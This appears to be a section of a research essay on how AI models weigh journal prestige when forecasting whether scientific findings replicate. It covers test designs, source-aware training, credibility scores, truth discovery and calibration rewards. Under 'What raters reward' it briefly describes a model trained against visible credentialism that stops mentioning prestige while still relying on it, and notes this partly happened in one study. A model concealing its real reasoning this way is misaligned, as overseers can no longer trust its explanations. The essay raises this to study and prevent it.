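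Another experiment shows that a system can get a respectable score with almost no knowledge of individual claims. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained trading agents on 402 replications, using 41 features that included measures of the venue. The agents then traded on 30 new SCORE claims, either alone or alongside researchers.

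When the agents traded alone, they priced every claim between 61% and 76%. Their average price was 67% for claims that replicated and 66% for claims that didn't, so they had almost no resolution. Their Brier score, calculated from the published prices, is still 0.249, compared with 0.246 for the mixed markets. Predicting 57% for every claim, the share that replicated, would also score 0.246. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets mostly match or outperform agents alone, but they base this on average absolute error, and the Brier scores differ by only 0.003.

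### What happens when the venue is removed

No published study seems to have tested current frontier models on a set of claims with unknown replication outcomes, with and without the venue's name. The closest studies each lack part of this design.

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had four models play the participants in 14 studies and checked whether the simulated answers supported the original findings. The best model had an F1 score of 77%. Nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so if a successful replication counts as the positive case, predicting success every time would score 78%.

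Scale Labs has a leaderboard for a related task, predicting the results of natural science experiments. The best model listed got about 25% right. But the top models there date from 2025, and predicting what an experiment will find is different from judging whether a reported finding will hold up.

*ReviewGuard* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of removing a source. The developers compared their system's ratings of 1,000 papers with and without author names, affiliations and email addresses. The rank correlation between the ratings and long-term scientific impact, which the system was built to predict, fell only from 0.776 to 0.768. This suggests that the system gains little accuracy from explicit author details. The details could still have influenced individual ratings, since many ratings could have changed without making the overall ranking more or less accurate. A paper's impact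 also doesn't establish whether its findings replicate.

*The Language of Non Replicable Research* used 299 replicated studies in psychology and behavioural economics and found that a paper's text helps predict replication even after accounting for many facts about the paper and its authors. To measure how much weight venue deserves, researchers would need to reverse this analysis and test whether knowing the venue improves a model's predictions once it has the text.

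That analysis would have its own pitfalls. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* examined a model trained on the text of 388 replicated studies and applied to more than 14,000 papers. It found duplicate papers in the training data and predictions that correlated with writing style. If a paper appears in both the training and test data, the model can recall the answer. If journals differ in house style, a model can learn to favour a journal's prose even when the journal's name is not in its input.

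### Tools that grade preprints by content

Some companies already sell or promote assessments of papers, which are supposed to be independent of venue. One of the best known is QED Science, whose tool breaks a paper into claims and assesses the evidence for each. Since November 2025, authors have been able to send it their preprints directly from bioRxiv and usually get a report within about 30 minutes, according to bioRxiv's *q.e.d Science* (2025).

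In July 2026, the company published "The 1%", a ranking of the past year's best life science preprints based on a score that combines originality and validity. Spichak (2026), in *Can AI Judge Study Quality?*, reports the company's claim that the score estimates a paper's quality more accurately than journal rank does, and with less bias.

In one test, QED took 100 preprints whose score conflicted with the standing of the journal that later published them, and asked experts which was right. The experts reached a confident verdict on 70 and sided with the score in just over 64% of these. With 70 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 75%. This is some evidence that the score is more accurate than journal rank where the two conflict, but journal rank is a weak baseline, and the verdicts were expert opinions rather than replication results.

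In *My Peer Review of The 1%*, the biologist Ran Blekhman, who has studied how researchers use bioRxiv, counted the author affiliations on the list and found Harvard, Stanford and MIT near the top. He argues that the list reproduces the prestige hierarchy it is supposed to replace. Oded Rechavi, a cofounder of QED, responds that researchers at such places have more funding and experience and so are more likely to do high-quality work.

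Neither argument is conclusive, because bias and a real difference in quality could produce the same list. QED could better test for bias by scoring the same preprints under different affiliations to see whether the scores change, and by checking whether highly scored preprints from famous and obscure institutions replicate equally often. Outsiders can't fully audit the method because the code is proprietary.

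Even an unbiased score would be a poor guide to belief, because originality raises the score and original claims are often less likely to be true before anyone looks at the evidence. A surprising preprint that scores 90 might deserve less confidence than an unsurprising one that scores 70. An assistant shouldn't treat the score as a probability until someone has compared scores with outcomes.

### What replication labels leave out

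Every test in this section depends on labels that mark which claims "held up", and these labels are imperfect. *Replication Markets* (2020) calls a single replication "only a proxy for truth" and says it should prompt a Bayesian update.

When replication results are used as labels for whether claims are true, errors in those results can make a well-calibrated model look too trusting. Suppose 55% of claims in one venue and 45% in another are true. If replications succeed for 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones, the observed replication rates will be about 46% and 39%. The gap between the venues, measured in log-odds, shrinks from 0.40 to 0.31. A model that gave the correct probabilities of truth would then appear to overweight the venue by about 30%, and both probabilities would look too high. To avoid this, testers should ask the model for the probability that a specified replication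 will succeed, or correct for the replication's error rates.

They also have to choose a measure of success, since no forecast can be calibrated to all of SCORE's measures at once. A venue gap could appear on one measure but not another. For example, a journal that publishes real but exaggerated effects would do well if a replication only had to find an effect in the same direction, and badly if it had to find one of the same size.

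A model trained since the SCORE outcomes became public in 2026 could also remember them instead of predicting them. Failed replications of famous papers get the most coverage, so memory could make a model seem especially good at judging papers from prestigious venues.

*ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can redo astrophysics papers, includes a useful check for memorized answers. Its developers stopped the agents from running code but still made them answer. The agents answered correctly in under 9% of cases, though the developers caution that this isn't a strict upper limit on contamination. An equivalent check for replication forecasts would give a model only a paper's title and ask what happened when others repeated the study. A model that doesn't answer may still have memorized something about the result, so it is safer to use replications that don't have results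 yet.

### A test that would meet these limits

A good test would combine real outcomes with changed labels:

1. Draw a random sample of recent claims from prestigious journals, ordinary journals and preprint servers, within the same fields and with similar study designs. Include preprints that no journal has published.
2. Before anyone runs the replications, record each model's forecasts under a fixed model version. Ask for the probability that a specified replication will meet a specified standard.
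3. Ask about each claim with its real venue, with no venue and with a different but plausible venue. Repeat each question several times in separate sessions to measure random variation, and do all this once with the abstract and once with the full paper.
4. Run replications large enough to detect effects much smaller than the original ones, and score them by several measures chosen beforehand.
5. Estimate the model's venue weight from the changed labels and the warranted weight from the outcomes, after accounting for content. Report the difference with its margin of error, separately for each field.
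6. Compare Brier scores and calibration with and without the real venue, for each kind of venue.

The last step checks whether the model uses the venue well. If seeing the real venue makes its forecasts worse, the model would do better to ignore venues until someone retrains it.

Parts of this are already under way. The Center for Open Science's *From Open Science to AI* describes a benchmark in which language models will forecast replication outcomes that nobody has observed yet. Expert teams will assess some of the same papers without knowing which ones other researchers are testing. To add a condition with the venue names removed, researchers would only need to run the models again.

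The replications are the expensive part. Measuring a gap of 0.40 reliably would take nearly 800 replications across two kinds of venue, about five times the number of papers SCORE replicated. A first version with 100 claims from each kind of venue would be more realistic, and could still detect a model that gives venues several times too much weight.

Reproducing a study takes less work than replicating it because the original data can be reused, and AI can now do much of that work. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), language models reanalysed the data from 180 studies. They produced a usable estimate for 169 and reached the original study's qualitative conclusion in 80% of those. Researchers could use this method on thousands of papers to measure how well a journal's name predicts the quality of its papers' analyses, although an assistant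 with the data can check the analyses itself. They would still need replications to measure how well the name predicts whether findings hold up in new data.

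## How source trust could be trained

If a test shows that a model gives venues too much weight, developers can try to correct this during pretraining, when the model retrieves documents, or in later training to improve its answers. Researchers have mostly tested these approaches on web pages and factual questions rather than journals, and usually on small models.

### Attaching sources to training text

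If a model learns a claim without learning where it came from, it can't check the source's record later. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this by inserting an identifier into the text of each training document. They continued training an existing model on 100,000 short documents of invented facts, such as where a fictitious person works. They then used some of the documents to teach the model to answer questions and name the document that supported each answer.

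The model could also name the right document with reasonable success when that document wasn't included in this second stage. But each fact appeared in only one document, whereas a real-world claim may appear in thousands. The method also doesn't teach a model which sources are right.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They left the domains out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinary model's average score on ten tests, using a third less training text.

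This benefit didn't depend on the sources' reputations. When the researchers replaced every domain with a random string, the average score was the same. The strings still showed which documents came from the same domain, and that grouping seems to be what helped. A model might therefore be able to learn what a journal's papers are like without seeing the journal's name.

Real names do affect such a model's answers, though. On a test of common sense, the model answered 60.9% of questions correctly when the prompt began with a trivia site's address, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved its answers.

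Labelling sources can also hurt a model's performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that models trained with such labels were worse at inferring hidden features of a text from a short extract. An assistant that has only an abstract may have a similar problem.

### How a model can learn which sources to believe

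Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that ordinary training can teach a model to rely more on one source than another. They represented two sources by random strings. In the first stage, they trained the model on statements from both sources (for example, that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra), along with questions and answers about xyz. One source's statements always matched the answers, and the other's never did.

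In the second stage, the model read new statements from both sources, without any answers to show which were right. When the researchers then asked about these statements, the model was more likely to answer as if the first source's were true, because of what it had learned about that source in the first stage.

The difference disappeared when the source's name did not predict accuracy, and grew as the name became more predictive. This is how source trust should work. But when the name correctly indicated accuracy 95% of the time, the model relied on it more than on the evidence, which is close to credentialism. It absorbed the good source's false statements more than the bad source's true ones, even though it had seen answers that showed which statements were true.

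The experiments used toy data and the effects were small. In one test, the model learned more from a source it had never seen than from the reliable one, a result the researchers couldn't explain.

In real training text, a source is useful if it helps the model predict other text. Textbooks and news stories repeat a famous journal's claims whether or not those claims later hold up, so a model could learn to trust widely repeated sources rather than accurate ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings can appear well supported. Developers might reduce the problem by placing replication results next to the original findings in the training text, though nobody seems to have tested this.

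### Credibility scores for retrieved documents

Developers can also give a model a credibility score for each document it retrieves. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) trains a model to use these scores when it answers. *CrAM* (2024) uses them without retraining the model. It identifies the most influential attention heads, the components that control how much the model draws on each part of its input, and reduces the weight they give to documents with low scores. This raised the rate of exactly correct answers by more than 20% on two datasets.

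*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses scores earlier, to decide which documents the model sees. In a test with 120 health documents, the method retrieved fewer planted low-credibility documents. However, every document had a label giving its source type, and a forger would not label a document honestly.

These methods are only as good as the source scores they use. If a developer scores famous journals "high" and preprint servers "low", a model that follows those scores exactly will be credentialist. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, criticise earlier work for scoring documents by their sources' reputation, which may not match the sources' reliability. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) warns that Media Bias/Fact Check, whose ratings of news outlets are often used by researchers, is contested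 and centred on English-language media.

Asking the model to rate sources isn't enough. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models' ratings of sources correlated at 0.41 with the sources' measured reliability and at 0.46 with how far the models changed their answers. Developers therefore need to improve both the ratings and the models' use of them. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

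### Working out reliability without labels

Truth discovery methods estimate both which claims are true and which sources are accurate, without anyone labelling either. TruthFinder, from 2007, was an early example. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied the idea to 2.8 billion facts from the web and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. They wanted an alternative to measures based on links, which mostly capture popularity and give high scores to many gossip sites.

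The basic method is a loop:

1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 80%.
2. Use the sources' accuracies to estimate the probability that each answer is true.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

If both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand and the sources are independent, a source with accuracy *a* multiplies the odds of its answer by *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 4 for an accuracy of 80%.

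This table shows two rounds with three invented sources. The last two columns give the probability that A's answer is right.

| Question | A | B | C | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 80% | 68% |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | 80% | 68% |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | 20% | 57% |

In round 1, all the sources count equally, so each majority answer gets a probability of 80%. Averaging the probabilities of each source's answers gives A an accuracy of 68%, and B and C 56% each. In round 2, A multiplies the odds of its answers by 2.1, and B and C by only 1.3 each. On question 5, A outweighs the other two together, so the probability of its answer rises from 20% to 57%. The new accuracies are 66% for A and 49% each for B and C.

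If the loop kept running, its accuracy estimates would move towards 100% for A and 40% for the others. Five questions are far too few to justify such confidence, so a developer would need to pull the estimates towards an average, as with journals that have few replications.

Copying causes a worse failure. Suppose A and B answer as before, but C now copies B, so the two outvote A on questions 3, 4 and 5. After two rounds, the loop estimates their accuracy at 98% and A's at 41%. A has gone from the most trusted source to the least trusted, although neither A nor B changed any answers. If the developer noticed the copying and removed C, A and B would correctly be tied on those three questions.

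Shared mistakes are the best clue to copying, because independent sources often give the same right answer but seldom the same wrong date of birth. Dong and colleagues noted that methods for detecting copying existed but hadn't been made to work for billions of sources. Researchers are still working on dependence between sources, for example in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026), which deals with AI agents. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out another limitation: these methods process all the claims together, which is awkward for a system that must decide about one claim immediately.

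A system can also lower its trust in a source because it misread that source. Dong and colleagues found that errors in extracting facts from pages were far more common than errors on the pages themselves, so they estimated the two separately. An assistant that misreads a paper's results table could likewise mark down the journal for an error that isn't in the paper.

Hwang and colleagues use a similar loop to score sources' credibility for retrieval. Their system answers a set of factual questions from each source separately, estimates which sources tend to be right, and gives those sources more weight when it answers users. The loop doesn't use prestige labels, but it could still favor famous journals, because news sites that repeat a journal's press release would raise the loop's estimate of that journal's accuracy.

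A source's reliability also varies by subject. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison method that estimates each source's accuracy separately for each domain. But the main obstacle to using truth discovery on research findings is that few studies address exactly the same question, so it is better suited to checking where a company is headquartered than whether a pill-reminder app works.

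### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers often train models by rewarding correct answers and giving nothing for wrong ones. A model trained this way is not penalized for claiming to be 99% sure of a guess. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, fixes this by giving a model its best expected score when it states its actual confidence.

Suppose a claim has probability *p* of replicating, given everything the model knows, and the model states *q*. Its expected squared error is:

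$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model can't change the last term, so it minimizes its expected error by stating *q* = *p*, which makes the other term zero. If *p* is 70%, an honest answer has an expected error of 0.21, while claiming 90% raises it to 0.25.

Because *p* depends on everything the model knows, this rule rewards the model for relying on the venue exactly as much as it helps predict the outcome. Nobody has to decide beforehand how much weight to give a famous journal.

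Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this rule with the usual reward for correct answers:

$$\text{reward} = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². This is *p*² for an honest model, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If it deliberately gave a wrong answer with 0% confidence, its confidence would be perfectly accurate, but its reward would be 0.

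Some proper scoring rules don't have this property. With the logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the combined reward, while accuracy was nearly the same (63.0% and 62.1%, respectively). In later work, *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts the Brier score from the reward for correctness, and *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a Brier reward with one based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

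Applying this to replication is simple in principle, because the claim is given and the model only has to state a probability. But there are far too few replication outcomes, since SCORE attempted to replicate only 274 claims and this experiment used 20,000 questions.

The reward for using the venue well is also tiny, only 0.0025 on the Brier score in the earlier example of two venues with replication rates of 55% and 45%. With 400 outcomes, chance moves the average score by about the same amount. Training on so few outcomes might reduce gross overconfidence, but it probably couldn't teach a model the right weight for each venue.

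The lessons may not carry over to other fields either. On kinds of questions that were not in its training, the model's calibration gap was 0.21, well below the ordinary method's 0.46 but well above the 0.03 on familiar questions. Most replication outcomes come from psychology and neighbouring fields, where prestige seems to predict little. A model trained on them could learn to ignore prestige everywhere, including in medical trials, where it seems to have some predictive value. Developers could add outcomes from medicine by comparing trials with pooled results, as Heidenreich and colleagues did.

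### Making a model use the record

Rewarding correct answers may not teach a model to consult a source's record. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Epistemic Context Learning* with two AI advisers, one always right and one always wrong. A small model saw how both had answered five earlier questions, then read their reasoning on a new maths problem. After training that rewarded only correct final answers, it solved 86.5% of these problems.

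The researchers then swapped the advisers' reliability on the new problems. A model that had relied on the advisers' records would have followed the wrong adviser and done very badly. This model still solved 81.1%, so it had mostly learned to judge the advisers' reasoning. That is useful when the reasoning can be checked, but it means the model had learned little about using a record.

Zhou and colleagues got better results by splitting the task. The model first saw only the records and was rewarded for naming the reliable adviser. It then saw the new problem and its own summary of the records, and it solved every test problem. When the researchers added the same reward without splitting the task, performance fell to 75.7%, because the model guessed who was reliable from the new answers instead of the records.

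An assistant could similarly assess a journal's replication record before reading the paper. But real journals differ much less in reliability than an adviser who is always right and one who is always wrong. The assistant would also need to estimate how much more reliable one journal is than another, rather than just name the most reliable one.

### Training on swapped labels

Another approach is to show a model the same evidence twice and change only the source's label. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, did this with labels that marked web sources as high or low trust. They wanted a label to affect the model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence, but not its verdict on whether the evidence supports a claim.

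Confidence and requests for evidence each changed in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But swapping the labels also changed between 4% and 23% of confident verdicts in the Qwen3 models tested. In the larger model, ordinary training for fact-checking raised the rate from 10.5% to 15.0% in the main test, although labels were not part of the reward. This may be because every claim with a low-trust source in the training data was paired with the verdict "refutes". A developer who trains a model on sound papers from famous journals and bad ones from obscure servers could create the same shortcut.

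To make verdicts depend less on the labels, the researchers trained the models on each claim with both the original and the swapped labels, and rewarded them for giving the same verdict both times. In the smaller model, this lowered the rate of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8% without reducing accuracy or making its confidence less responsive to the labels. In the larger model, it had no detectable effect. The training didn't reduce complete reversals, from "supports" to "refutes", in either model.

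Keeping the verdict fixed makes sense when the question is what a text supports, but the source should sometimes change the verdict when the question is whether a claim is *true*. For example, if an assistant gives a claim a 48% probability of being true based on the content alone, and the venue deserves an extra 0.31 in log-odds, the assistant should raise the probability to 56%.

Penalising every difference between the two versions would therefore teach a model to discard useful information. In the pill-reminder case, the venues' invented records justified moving from 24% to 30%. A penalty on any movement would favour an assistant that stayed at 24%. A better penalty compares the movement with the warranted venue weight:

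$$\text{penalty} = (\text{model's change in log-odds} - \text{warranted change})^2$$

The penalty would be zero for an assistant that moved from 24% to 30%, 0.10 for one that stayed at 24%, and about 0.7 for one that jumped to 50%. Where the warranted weight is zero, as for a machine-checked proof, the penalty applies to any change in the estimate.

Swapped copies can also do harm when combined with a reward for honest probabilities. Suppose 55 of 100 claims from one venue replicate and 45 of 100 from another. If a developer adds a copy of each claim with the other venue's name and the same outcome, each name is attached to all 200 claims, of which 100 replicated. The best forecast is then 50% for both venues, so the model learns to ignore the venue names. Su and colleagues avoided this by rewarding only the verdict, not the model's confidence.

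### What raters reward

Developers also train models on people's preferences between answers, and raters may like impressive citations. Suppose only one of two otherwise equally good answers cites a famous journal, and raters choose it 60% of the time. A reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices, would then give such citations a bonus of 0.41 in log-odds. The assistant would learn to cite famous journals whenever it could, whether or not their findings hold up. Hiding venue names from raters would remove the bonus, but someone else would need to check that the cited papers exist and say what the assistant claims.

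Training a model not to appear credentialist could make matters worse. If raters mark down answers that mention prestige, the easiest change for the model is to stop mentioning prestige while still relying on it. This partly happened when Jinadu and colleagues told models to ignore prestige. Developers should therefore base the reward on how the model's probabilities change when venue names change, not on its explanations.

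Even then, a model may learn to handle only the kinds of changes used in its training. Su and colleagues also tested their smaller model on changes that weren't in its training. Adding a reward for matching verdicts made the model slightly better on swapped labels but about a percentage point worse when the labels dropped by one level, for example from high to medium. A model trained on swapped journal names should likewise be tested on other changes, such as a different university for the authors or a different citation count.
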